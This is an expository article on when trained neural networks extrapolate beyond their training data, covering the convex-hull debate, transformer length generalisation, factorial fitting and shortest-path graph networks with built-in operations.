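# Extrapolation in neural networks: when a trained network computes a function and when it only interpolates

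## What interpolation, extrapolation and computation mean for a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function reproduces a collection of examples, such as photographs with their labels, sums with their answers, or today's weather with tomorrow's. People then use the network on new inputs. Predicting for inputs that resemble the examples is called interpolation, and predicting for inputs that lie beyond them, such as larger numbers or longer sums, is called extrapolation.

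Results on extrapolation have been mixed for more than thirty years. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments from 1992 in which simple networks failed to continue polynomials past their training data, but also some later networks that handled graphs much larger than any in their training sets.

### Networks and training

A feedforward network takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a fixed activation function to each result. The next layer does the same to that output with its own weights. With one hidden layer, the formula is f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where σ is the activation function. Without σ, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map. The most common choice in theoretical work is ReLU, max(0, z), which is zero for negative z and equal to z otherwise. In a ReLU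 network with one hidden layer and a single input number, each hidden unit adds at most one kink to the graph, so the graph consists of connected straight pieces. Older networks often used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends.

Training uses a loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are, such as the squared difference from the correct ones. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss on the training examples, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. The loss does not include errors on inputs outside the training set.

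Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted x² between −3 and 3 with ReLU networks of twelve hidden units. Going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of kinks in use rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the improvement came from better placement of the kinks. The fitted network approximates the curve with about a dozen short straight lines and contains no squaring operation.

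Current language models use the transformer architecture, which works on a sequence of tokens. A token can be a word, a piece of a word or a single digit, and each one is converted into a list of numbers. In an attention layer, every position computes how relevant other positions are to it and takes a weighted average of information from them. A feedforward network then processes each position separately. Designers usually add some code for position, because averaging alone ignores order. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces the next token. The number of layers is the same for any input length, so a longer input does not get a longer chain of dependent steps within the pass.

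### Outside the training data

Xu and colleagues define extrapolation error as the average loss between a trained network's output f(x) and the true function's value g(x), where x is drawn from a distribution P over inputs outside D. Here D is the support of the training distribution, which is roughly the set of inputs that could have appeared in training. The error can depend heavily on P. The same network may have a tiny error just past the edge of D and an enormous one further out, so saying that it "extrapolates" without specifying P is incomplete.

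A claim that a network extrapolates is also incomplete without a description of how the inputs lie outside the training range. The simplest difference is magnitude, as when a network trained on values from −3 to 3 receives a 6, or a graph network receives edge weights larger than those it trained on. Inputs can also be longer. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. The number of steps a task requires can change even when magnitude and length do not. For example, a network given a pointer table of fixed size may have to follow one pointer or ten in succession. Length and steps often grow together, but deciding whether most bits in an input are ones takes a single average whether there are 8 bits or 256.

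### Why universal approximation does not help

People who think networks can learn anything usually cite the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko, Ken-ichi Funahashi and Kurt Hornik's group proved early versions in the late 1980s. Under the theorem, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function g on a closed and bounded set K of inputs, provided its activation function is continuous and not a polynomial. For any tolerance ε above zero, some such network stays within ε of g everywhere on K. The network may need a huge number of units, and the theorem gives no method for finding its weights.

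Approximating a function on K does not determine its values outside K. Let K be the interval from −3 to 3, and consider the functions x² + c·max(0, |x| − 3), where c is any number. Inside K the second term is zero, so all of these functions equal x². At x = 6 they equal 36 + 3c, which is 36 if c is 0, 66 if c is 10, and 6 if c is −10. A network that approximates one of them on K approximates all of them on K, and no number of examples from K can distinguish them. Rocha and colleagues point out that extra layers allow a finer fit inside the bounded set but leave the values outside it just as undetermined.

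Assumptions about the target can narrow the choice. Analytic functions (those that equal a power series around every point), such as polynomials and sines, are determined everywhere by their values on any interval, and the functions above with c ≠ 0 are not analytic. *Into the danger zone* (2026) assumes this kind of strong smoothness and derives error rates for extrapolation, on domains whose extent depends on how regular the target is. It also points to a growing number of scientific applications in which trained networks generalise much further from their data than pessimistic guarantees suggest. Assuming a smooth target therefore allows some extrapolation, but only over a limited domain, and the assumption needs justification.

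What a network does beyond its data therefore depends on what its architecture and training favour. Xu and colleagues observe that gradient descent constrains the outcome even where the data do not, so that ReLU networks, for instance, continue in straight lines. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) thus seems to go too far in calling the behaviour of flexible models arbitrary wherever information is missing. In the experiments of Rocha and colleagues, a sigmoid network fitted to x² between −3 and 3 levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. They also discuss a finding by Kang and colleagues that networks with high-dimensional inputs tend to drift towards a constant, close to the best single guess for the training data. These continuations are quite regular, but none of them follows x².

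Sometimes the favoured continuation is correct. Rocha and colleagues name two conditions for this. The network must be able to express the target exactly, and the data must single it out. A ReLU network can express |x|, which consists of two straight lines, and after training on an interval around zero it extrapolates with essentially no error. It cannot express x² over the whole real line. A sawtooth with fifty teeth meets the first condition but can fail the second, since a network trained on three teeth does not produce the other forty-seven. Rocha and colleagues conclude from cases like these that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its representation is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. This looks too strict as an account of useful prediction, since an approximate answer slightly outside the training range is often good enough.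 It is harder to dispute as a requirement for correct answers arbitrarily far out.

### The dispute over the convex hull

Some researchers define interpolation purely by geometry, as prediction at points inside the convex hull of a data set. The hull contains every weighted average of the data points whose weights are not negative and add up to one; in the plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) used this definition and reported finding no earlier definition of interpolation in the machine-learning literature. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) used the same definition in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* and concluded that interpolation almost never happens for data with more than about 100 dimensions, so the models in everyday use are all extrapolating.

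The geometry is sound. A blog post by Ruis (2021), also titled *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, reproduces the simulation with points drawn from a normal distribution. In it, a new point has an even chance of falling inside the hull with about 10 examples in two dimensions and about 250 in seven. Elekes (1986) proved in *A geometric inequality and the complexity of computing volume* that the hull of N points in a d-dimensional ball fills at most N/2^d of the ball's volume. The bound holds because N smaller balls together cover the hull. Each has as its diameter the line from the centre to one of the points, so it has at most half the radius of the large ball and at most 1/2^d of its volume. If points are spread evenly through the ball, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull is therefore below 10⁻¹⁸ with 100 dimensions and a trillion examples.

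Balestriero and colleagues also give a lower threshold, 2^(d/2)/d examples, or about 11 trillion in 100 dimensions, above which a new point should almost surely fall inside the hull of the examples. But Bárány (2001) gives this figure for a different event, that none of the N points lies in the hull of the others. By Elekes's inequality, a single new point has a chance below 10⁻¹⁷ of falling inside the hull of 11 trillion examples, and an even chance requires at least 2⁹⁹ examples, around 6 × 10²⁹. Correcting the error therefore strengthens the paper's conclusion.

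Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues projected MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, onto a few random directions and measured the share of test images inside the hull of the training images. It was 83% in 10 dimensions, 12% in 20 and zero in 30. Because networks classify such test images well, the researchers conclude that the definition is a poor guide to performance, and they end by hoping for a better one.

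*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) replied that the count was made in the wrong space. A trained classifier's last hidden layer may have 128 units whose activities vary in only a few independent ways. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress these activities into a few numbers and reconstruct them. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and better classifiers needed fewer. Nearly all test images fell inside the hull in this smaller space.

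This does not quite settle the matter in favour of interpolation, because a nonlinear change of coordinates need not preserve convexity. A point can be inside the hull in one description of the data and outside it in another, and neither description is obviously the true one. A 16-dimensional bottleneck gave a more informative result, since about half the test images fell inside the hull and half outside. Bonnasse-Gahot could then compare two predictors of a correct answer, membership of the hull and distance to the nearest training example. Distance was the better predictor. The network usually classified a point just outside the hull correctly, but was more likely to misclassify a point inside it that was far from any training example. The networks were small and the tasks were image classification, so the result may not carry over to arithmetic or graph search.

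Both papers conclude that the hull is an unreliable test of extrapolation. The support of the training data is a better test for procedures such as addition and sorting. A new photograph from the same source as the training photographs lies within the support even if it lies outside their hull. A 256-bit string lies outside the training range of a network trained only on strings of 8 to 32 bits, regardless of the geometry used. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) still reports, as one perspective among several, the hull-based view that high dimension turns generalisation into extrapolation.

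### When a network computes the function

A network that answers correctly on its training range may only have memorised a table of answers. To distinguish this from computing a function, Altabaa and colleagues treat a task as one description that covers every input size n. A large enough model could memorise all the answers for any single n, but a model of fixed size cannot memorise them for every n. The table for 32-bit strings already has about four billion entries, and the one for 256-bit strings has more than 10⁷⁷. A working test is therefore whether the same trained weights give correct answers at sizes on which the network never trained. If they do, the network computes a function, as far as anyone can tell from its answers.

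Their experiments apply a version of it, in which a transformer trained on sizes up to 32 passes if its accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores zero, exceeds 90% at every size up to 256. Transformers pass on majority, the task of deciding whether most bits are ones, but fail on parity, the task of deciding whether the number of ones is odd.

Passing the test is evidence that a network computes the function, but not proof. A network with 90% accuracy still makes errors, and one that is correct up to length 256 may fail at length 10,000. Theory cannot always rule out such failures. According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), no computable bound exists in general for how long the training inputs must be to guarantee correctness at all lengths. The cause of a failure is also ambiguous. Some theorists would attribute it to how gradient descent learns, as *On Interpolation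 Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) does when it describes the trained predictor as able only to interpolate among features that the training data populate. Others would look for an obstacle specific to the task.

### Representing, learning, and writing things down

A transformer can fail to learn a function that it could represent, and parity appears to be an example. For strings of one fixed length, it is easy to choose weights by hand that compute parity. An attention layer averages the bits, which gives the share of ones, and a ReLU layer with about as many units as there are bits applies a zigzag function to that share, giving 0 at even counts and 1 at odd counts. A modest transformer can therefore represent parity at that length. Yet the transformers of Altabaa and colleagues did not even fit their training data on parity, which suggests an obstacle in training.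 They describe one possible obstacle, from work by Hahn and Rofin. Flipping any single bit changes the parity, whereas most flips leave a majority unchanged. For functions as sensitive as parity, good weight settings are sharp and isolated, which makes them hard for gradient descent to find.

Across the whole set of tasks, theoretical predictions that a task is hard held up much better than predictions that it is easy. This would be expected if many of the "easy" predictions rely on hand-built weights that training has no particular tendency to reach.

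All of this concerns one forward pass, but a language model can also write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and read them back before it answers. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) gives a scheme for parity in which the model writes "even" and "odd" alternately until it has written one more word than there are ones in the input. The last word is the answer. For 1101, the model writes even, odd, even, odd. At each step it only has to compare two counts, much as it does for majority.

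With enough written steps, a transformer can in principle carry out any computation, but it may not be able to learn to do so at lengths beyond its training. Kraus and colleagues analyse an idealised model of learning with a fixed vocabulary and standard codes for position. In that model, written steps that generalise reliably to greater lengths can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that also bounds what a single forward pass can do. The limit disappears if the vocabulary can grow with the problem, so that each memory location has its own label, and if the model records changes of value instead of copying everything out. In their experiments, transformers trained from scratch on parity and two harder tasks did not generalise to longer chains of thought with the old format, and did better with the new one.

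When a system can run code, the network only has to write a correct program, and an ordinary interpreter carries out the steps at any size the machine can hold. Reports of a score therefore need to state the test conditions. Altabaa and colleagues also gave their tasks to five pretrained language models with written reasoning switched off. None of the five reached 90% on majority at 128 bits, a task that the researchers' own far smaller transformers had learned from examples.

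## Factorials: why a fitted network falls behind outside its training range

The factorial n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, so 5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120. It makes a good first case because the input is a single number and the right answer is always known. The network is trained on small values of n and tested on larger ones. As n increases, n! eventually outgrows every polynomial and every exponential such as 10ⁿ.

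### A worked example

Suppose a ReLU network with one hidden layer fits n! perfectly for n = 1 to 10. Its graph is made of straight pieces, and the simplest such graph has a kink at each whole number from 2 to 9. The last piece rises from 9! = 362,880 to 10! = 3,628,800, a slope of 3,265,920. With no kink beyond 10, the network keeps that slope for all larger n. At n = 12 it predicts 10,160,640, but the true value is 479,001,600, about 47 times as large. At n = 15 it predicts 19,958,400, and the true value is 65,520 times as large.

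This is an illustration, and a real fit need not continue the last segment exactly. Training may place a kink between 9 and 10, or a little beyond 10, which would change the final slope. A real fit would probably also be poor for the small factorials, because squared loss depends on absolute error, and an error of 0.1% at 10! is about 3,600, five times the whole of 6!. But no slope keeps the prediction accurate as n grows. A line that starts at 10! and hits 12! exactly is still about 1,100 times too low at n = 15.

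When outputs span so many sizes, the usual remedy is to fit their logarithm. The network then learns log₁₀ n!, which rises from 0 to only 6.56 over the training range, and the user raises 10 to the predicted power. The last segment now has a slope of exactly 1, because the step from 9! to 10! multiplies by 10. If that segment continues, the prediction grows by a factor of 10 at every later step, while the factorial grows by factors of 11, 12, 13 and so on. The prediction is close at first, but it is 67 times too low at n = 20 and about 10⁶¹ times too low at n = 100.

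How many times too low each continuation is:

| n | n! | Line continuing n! | Line continuing log₁₀ n! |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3.99 × 10⁷ | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 4.79 × 10⁸ | 47 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 1.31 × 10¹² | 65,520 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 2.43 × 10¹⁸ | 6.7 × 10¹⁰ | 67 |
| 100 | 9.33 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 3.1 × 10¹⁴⁹ | 2.6 × 10⁶¹ |

Taking the logarithm would have worked completely for 2ⁿ, because the logarithm of 2ⁿ is a straight line. The logarithm of n! keeps curving upwards, but so slowly that it looks almost straight over a short range.

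### Why the continuation is straight

Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that every ReLU network of fixed depth and width becomes linear far enough from the origin. For any direction u, there are a matrix W and a vector b such that the network's output f satisfies f(zu) − (zWu + b) → 0 as the distance z grows. In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit computes max(0, az + c) along a ray from the origin, for some numbers a and c, so it switches on or off at most once. Beyond the last switch, every unit is either zero or linear in z, so their weighted sum is linear too. In a deeper network, the later layers then receive linear inputs, and the same argument applies to them.

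This proof doesn't involve training, so it leaves open where the last switch lies. A large enough network could in principle follow n! up to n = 1,000 and go straight only after that. Xu and colleagues closed much of this gap with a theorem about ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss. They start at a distance t from the origin in a direction v and measure the network's average slope over any further distance h, [f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h. As t grows, this slope tends to a constant β that depends on the direction and the training data. The slope is within ε of β once t exceeds some multiple of 1/ε, so the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/t.

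The proof again relies on counting how often hidden units switch on or off. A hidden unit with weights w and constant c is on at the point tv when w·v + c/t is positive. As t grows, c/t approaches zero, and the unit settles into a state determined only by the sign of w·v. With random initial weights, the share of units that have not yet settled is roughly proportional to 1/t.

The theorem holds in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns by infinitely small gradient steps. No real network meets these conditions, so Xu and colleagues also measured how close to linear the predictions of real networks are. They trained networks of two and four layers in more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each, they picked 5,000 random directions and recorded about 100 predictions per direction, from the edge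 of the training data to ten times its radius beyond that edge. They then fitted a line to the predictions in each direction and computed R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. According to the main text, R² was always above 0.99. The appendix gives a more specific and presumably more accurate figure, with R² above 0.99 in more than 96% of the results for simple nonlinear targets.

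An R² of 0.99 is weaker evidence of linearity than it sounds, since a perfect quadratic sampled over the same stretch would reach about 0.96. The prediction errors are more informative. Networks trained on inputs between −1 and 1 or closer to zero, then tested on inputs as far out as 10, failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. *Extrapolating from neural network models* (2020) found the same failure for x² in a simpler test, where the predictions formed a visibly straight line beyond the training interval from 0 to 1.

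Continuing in a straight line is correct when the target is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that a ReLU network in the same idealised regime recovers a linear target everywhere as the number of examples grows, provided that the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. The networks they trained also extrapolated linear targets well across many settings. However, in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018), networks with three hidden layers of eight units learned the identity function, whose output equals its input, and their error rose steeply on both sides of the training range. The error was larger with more strongly curved activation functions. Many of these networks could have represented the identity exactly, so the failure came from training.

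Ziyin and colleagues proved that networks with the S-shaped activation function tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, instead tend to a constant along every ray, because each hidden unit in the first layer eventually saturates. Neither a sloped line nor a constant can follow a repeating wave, so ReLU and tanh networks both fail to extrapolate periodic functions, however many periods the training data contain. The proofs depend only on how the activation function behaves at very large inputs, and Ziyin and colleagues extend the result to common variants of ReLU.

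Their remedy is an activation function called Snake, x + sin²(x). They proved that a wide enough network of Snake units can approximate any continuous, piecewise smooth periodic function over the whole real line, which no network of ReLU units can do. In their experiments, a trained Snake network continued a sine wave with the right frequency and a slightly wrong amplitude. Snake would not help with factorials, since it never exceeds x + 1 and a stack of such layers still grows at most linearly. Other changes to the architecture also help with some functions and not others. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) compares a standard network with a modified one. The modification cut the mean squared extrapolation error from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine, but only from 0.218 to 0.149 on a quadratic, and it raised the error from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on tanh.

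### The growth argument

No fixed ReLU network can compute n! for every n. For any such network f, there are constants A and B such that |f(n)| ≤ An + B for all n, and n! eventually exceeds any bound of this form. This holds for any training method and any amount of data.

Units that multiply let a network's output grow faster, but still not as fast as a factorial. If each hidden unit squares its input, each layer at most doubles the degree, so L layers give a polynomial of degree at most 2^L. For any fixed degree d, the ratio n!/n^d grows without limit. *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025), a survey of networks that multiply quantities element by element, includes a theorem that, in the neural tangent kernel regime, a trained polynomial network of degree N extrapolates as a polynomial of degree at most N.

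The argument applies only above some value of n, which can be large. Ten squaring layers allow a degree of 1,024, and n! does not overtake n¹⁰²⁴ until n = 1,192, so the growth of n! alone would not stop such a network from being right up to n = 1,000.

Ten examples are not enough to identify the right polynomial. Exactly one polynomial of degree 9 or less passes through the ten training points. It gives 23,897,269 at n = 11, which is 40% too low, and at n = 15 it is too low by a factor of 379. Infinitely many polynomials of degree 10 also fit the same points. Extra capacity can make extrapolation worse even when the target is a polynomial. Xu and colleagues found that two-layer networks with squaring units extrapolated a quadratic well, while four-layer networks of the same kind, which can express higher powers, did not.

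### Stirling's formula as a counterexample

It would be wrong to conclude that a network of fixed depth must always fall behind the factorial. Stirling's formula, n! ≈ √(2πn)·(n/e)ⁿ, has the same number of operations for every n. In logarithms it reads

ln n! ≈ (n + ½) ln n − n + ½ ln 2π.

A network with suitable units could compute Stirling's approximation to n! in a few layers. A logarithm unit produces ln n, a product unit multiplies it by n + ½, a linear step subtracts n and adds 0.919, and an exponential unit converts the result into an estimate of n!. At n = 10 the estimate is 3,598,696, which is 0.83% below the true value of 3,628,800. The percentage error shrinks as n grows. *Sinc integrals and tiny numbers* (2015) quotes a proof that n! exceeds the formula by a factor between e^(1/(12n+1)) and e^(1/(12n)), so the error at n = 100 is about 0.083%. The growth argument does not apply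 to this network because an exponential unit fed by a product can outgrow every polynomial.

So the barrier depends on which operations the network has. Some designs include units beyond the usual ones. *Extrapolation and learning equations* (2016), for example, describes the Equation Learner, whose layers contain units with two inputs as well as units with one. But Stirling's formula shows only that good weights exist, not that fitting the network to factorials would produce them.

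A published experiment on factorials bears on this, although it searches for formulas instead of training a network to output numbers. Kunjir, Popova and colleagues (2026), in *New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression*, gave two search programs the values of ln n! in steps of 0.01, using the standard extension of the factorial to fractional n. The programs could combine addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, logarithms and constants. One of them, PyOperon, keeps a population of formulas, recombines the better ones and tunes their constants. From data up to n = 30 it arrived at

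ln n! ≈ (0.999697n + 0.492776) · ln(1.180865n + 1.001234) − 1.164677n.

For large n this is close to (n + ½) ln n − n, the leading part of Stirling's formula, which the researchers had not supplied. The error in n! is at most 0.012% between n = 1 and 30, and about 1.0% at n = 100. A straight line through the values of log₁₀ n! at n = 29 and 30 would give an estimate of 100! that is too small by a factor of about 10²².

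This extrapolation is impressive but limited. The coefficient 0.999697 should be 1, and the error is multiplied by n ln n and then magnified by the exponential. The formula's result is about 46% too low at n = 1,000 and too low by a factor of about 350,000 at n = 10,000. A formula of nearly the right form stays accurate much further outside the training range than a straight line does, but it eventually fails if its constants are only fitted.

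The other program, DSO, uses a small neural network to propose formulas and rewards it for good ones. Given data up to 10, 20 or 30, it returned variants of n · ln(0.36n + 0.36 ln(n + C) − ε). Kunjir and colleagues take the stable coefficient 0.36 as a sign that DSO had found a genuine property of the factorial. That seems generous, because Stirling's formula has 1/e ≈ 0.368 in that place, and C rose from 5.0 to 6.9 to 8.4 as the range widened, which looks more like a flexible curve adjusting to its data. A coefficient of 0.368 appeared only with data up to 100.

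Kunjir and colleagues got far better results when they supplied Stirling's formula and three levels of a known continued fraction for its error, and had the programs find only the remaining tail. Between 1 and 30, PyOperon's tail had a maximum error of 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for DSO's. At n = 100, however, DSO's formula was about eleven times more accurate. DSO's tail was close to the next two levels of the true fraction, whereas PyOperon's contained a small constant that the true fraction does not have. Anyone choosing the formula with the smaller maximum error on the training range would have chosen the one that extrapolates worse.

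### Approximate and exact answers

Stirling's formula misses 10! by about 30,000, an error of 0.83%. That is acceptable in many physical calculations but useless for someone who needs the exact integer. As n grows, the relative error shrinks but the absolute error grows, and for 20! it is about 10¹⁶.

Adding a fixed number of correction terms to Stirling's formula would not be enough to compute every factorial exactly. *Dances between continuous and discrete* (2019) examines how many terms of Euler's summation formula, which extends Stirling's, are needed to compute a factorial to the nearest whole number. The factorial of 50 takes 27 terms and the factorial of 100 takes 75. Exact computation does not necessarily require more layers, however, because circuits of constant depth can multiply long lists of whole numbers exactly if their width can grow with the length of the list.

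The number format of the output also limits which factorials a network can return. The common 32-bit floating-point format cannot hold 14! exactly, and 35! exceeds its maximum of about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The largest factorial that fits in a 64-bit integer is 20!. JAX, a numerical library popular in machine learning, does not support exact factorials, and its developers give this as the reason. A network with one 32-bit output therefore cannot return 35! directly, whatever it has learned. It would have to output a logarithm or a string of digits.

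### Multiplying step by step

People usually compute a factorial by repeated multiplication. They start with k = 1 and a running product p = 1, then repeatedly replace (k, p) with (k + 1, (k + 1)p). After n − 1 steps, p equals n!. Because the rule is the same at every step, a system that has learned it and can repeat it as often as necessary could in principle compute n! for any n. The main difficulty would then be performing each step accurately rather than fitting the whole factorial curve.

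Small errors in the step accumulate. If each multiplication comes out 1% too high, the product after 100 steps is too high by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by about 10%. The straight line in logarithms is off by a factor of 10⁶¹, so even a mediocre learned step would be a large improvement if its error stayed at 1%.

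A multiplier trained only on the steps up to 10! would probably fail on the next one. It has seen running products no larger than 9! = 362,880 and factors no larger than 10, but the next step is 11 × 3,628,800, where both numbers lie outside its training range. Multiplying both inputs by t multiplies their product by t², while a ReLU network's output eventually becomes linear in t. Huybrechs (2025), in *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks*, shows how to build good ReLU multipliers by hand from the identity xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²), with an error that falls exponentially with depth. But the construction approximates the square on a bounded interval, so a running product that keeps growing will leave it. Huybrechs also notes that the depth of a feedforward network limits how many steps of a recursion it can carry out, so a long product requires running the network in a loop.

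Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which is linear. Each step adds log₁₀(k + 1) to the running total, but the network still has to compute that logarithm. A ReLU network fitted to log₁₀ k for k = 1 to 10 would continue beyond 10 with a slope of about 0.046 per unit, while the true curve keeps flattening. The resulting factorial is about 5 times too high at n = 20 and about 10¹²⁶ times too high at n = 100. At n = 20 this is closer than the direct fit of log₁₀ n!, which gives a factorial 67 times too low, but at n = 100 it is far worse. The same recursion would work if the network had an exact logarithm unit.

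Another option is to store the running product as a list of digits. Each elementary operation then involves only small numbers, however large the product is, and rounding between steps can remove small errors before they build up. But the system would have to handle longer lists instead of larger values.

A network can also predict only the recurrence rule and leave a program to calculate the terms. *Deep Symbolic Regression for Recurrent Sequences* (d'Ascoli, Kamienny and colleagues, 2022) trained transformers to continue a number sequence from its first terms. One version wrote a recurrence, which a program then evaluated. Its notation can also express the factorial rule uₙ = n · uₙ₋₁. Another version predicted the next terms directly. On new sequences of real numbers from the generator used in training, the version that wrote rules got the next ten terms right in 43% of cases, compared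 with 29% for direct prediction. Its accuracy also stayed nearly flat as the number of predicted terms increased, while direct prediction became less accurate.

Direct prediction did better than rule-writing on 10,000 sequences from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, getting the next ten terms right in 27% of cases compared with 19%. D'Ascoli and colleagues attribute this to the many sequences there that have no simple formula. The network that produces the rule also has a training range, even though the arithmetic that applies the rule does not. Its training sequences all started from terms between −10 and 10. When d'Ascoli and colleagues drew the first terms from −100 to 100 instead, its accuracy on real-number sequences fell from 61% to 28%, counting answers within 1% as correct.

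## Shortest paths: building the right operation into the network

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, like towns joined by roads, and each edge can have a weight, such as the road's length. The shortest-path task is to find the smallest total weight of any route from a source node to each other node. As with factorials, applying one small rule repeatedly gives the answer. But this rule is mostly addition, which a ReLU network can extrapolate, and the rest is a minimum, which a designer can build into the network.

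### The update rule and its network

The Bellman–Ford algorithm starts with a distance of 0 at the source and infinity everywhere else. In round k, the distance at each node u becomes

dₖ(u) = min over v of [dₖ₋₁(v) + w(v, u)],

where v runs over u and its neighbours, w(v, u) is the weight of the edge between them, and w(u, u) = 0. After k rounds, dₖ(u) is the length of the shortest route with at most k edges.

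Take a graph with source S, three other nodes A, B and T, and edges S–A of weight 1, S–B of weight 4, A–B of weight 2, A–T of weight 6 and B–T of weight 2:

| Round | S | A | B | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

In round 3, T receives 1 + 6 = 7 from A and 3 + 2 = 5 from B, and its new distance is 5.

A graph neural network has the same structure. It stores a list of numbers at every node. In each round, a small feedforward network turns each neighbour's numbers and the edge weight into a message, and the node combines the messages it receives into a new list. Every node uses the same learned weights, so the network accepts graphs of any size. Xu and colleagues point out that the architecture already provides the loops over nodes and rounds, so the network only has to learn the step inside them.

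Many graph networks combine messages by adding them, which makes the minimum hard to learn. Suppose the network converts a message a into φ(a) and needs φ(a) + φ(b) to equal the smaller of a and b. When a and b are equal, φ(a) has to be a/2. The messages 7 and 5 then give 6, their average, instead of 5. Applying a second function to the sum can correct this. If φ(a) = e^(−3a) and the second function maps the sum s to −(ln s)/3, the result is 4.999. But both functions are strongly curved, and a ReLU network that has fitted them for short distances will continue them in straight lines at longer distances. If the network takes the minimum of the messages instead, the feedforward part only has to learn the linear function d + w.

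Xu and colleagues call this linear algorithmic alignment. They had earlier defined alignment more loosely, counting a network as aligned with an algorithm if it can simulate the algorithm with a few modules that are each easy to learn. Alignment in that sense helps with interpolation. They conjecture that for extrapolation the modules should be linear, so the designer has to build any nonlinear operation into the architecture or the input representation.

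A linear step still needs suitable training data. Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues, which covers linear targets, assumes data in every direction from the origin. Ordinary linear regression needs less because it fits only linear functions. A ReLU network can also express |x|, which equals x for all positive inputs, so positive examples fit both functions equally well. Distances and edge weights are never negative, so strictly the theorem does not apply to the shortest-path step. This probably matters little, since larger graphs and weights do not produce negative inputs either.

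### Errors with and without the right operation

Xu and colleagues tested the idea on three tasks. In the first, the network computes the maximum degree of a graph, which is the largest number of edges at any node. The second is shortest paths, and the third is the n-body problem, in which the network predicts the velocities of objects that attract each other by gravity. For the two graph tasks, the test graphs included unseen sizes, structures, edge weights and node features. The table gives the average percentage error of a standard network and of one with the right operation or input features.

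| Task | Standard, within range | Standard, outside | Modified, within range | Modified, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum degree | 6.5 | 70.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shortest paths | 6.1 | 43.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| n-body, new distances | 1.2 | 11.0 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| n-body, new masses | 1.2 | 6.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The original n-body network received each object's mass, position and velocity, and had to work out a force that falls with the square of the distance. The improved version kept the same architecture but also received, for each pair of objects, m(x′ − x)/|x′ − x|³, where m is the mass of the attracting object and x′ − x points towards it. These terms add no information, but they already contain all of Newton's law except the constant, so the network only has to add them, multiply by a constant and add the old velocity.

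The networks needed sufficiently varied training graphs as well as the right architecture. When computing a graph's maximum degree, networks that took the maximum had an error of 94.5% after training only on paths, where no node has more than two edges, and 0.0% after training on trees. For shortest paths, networks that took the minimum had errors of 33.6% after training on paths, 19.3% on trees, 8.9% on complete graphs, in which every pair of nodes has an edge, and 0.0% on general graphs.

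Xu and colleagues proved that an idealised network learns the maximum degree function if four quantities vary independently across the training graphs: the maximum degree, the minimum degree, and each of these multiplied by the number of nodes that have it. The condition is sufficient but apparently not necessary, because networks trained on complete graphs, where the maximum and minimum degree are equal, had an error of only 0.1%.

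### Units for arithmetic and formulas

Trask and colleagues applied the same approach to arithmetic in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*. They began with the failure of ordinary networks to extrapolate the identity function, averaging the error over 100 networks trained on −5 to 5 and tested on −20 to 20. The first part of their solution is a layer with no activation function and weights of the form tanh(p)·σ(q), where σ is the sigmoid and p and q are learned. These weights lie between −1 and 1 and tend to settle near −1, 0 or 1, so the layer adds and subtracts its inputs without rescaling them.

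The full unit, called a NALU, also multiplies and divides by working with logarithms:

m = exp(W log(|x| + ε)),

where W contains the same weights and the small constant ε avoids the logarithm of zero. With weights of 1, the inputs 3 and 4 give exp(log 3 + log 4) = 12. A gate g between 0 and 1 then mixes the sum a = Wx with the product, as g·a + (1 − g)·m.

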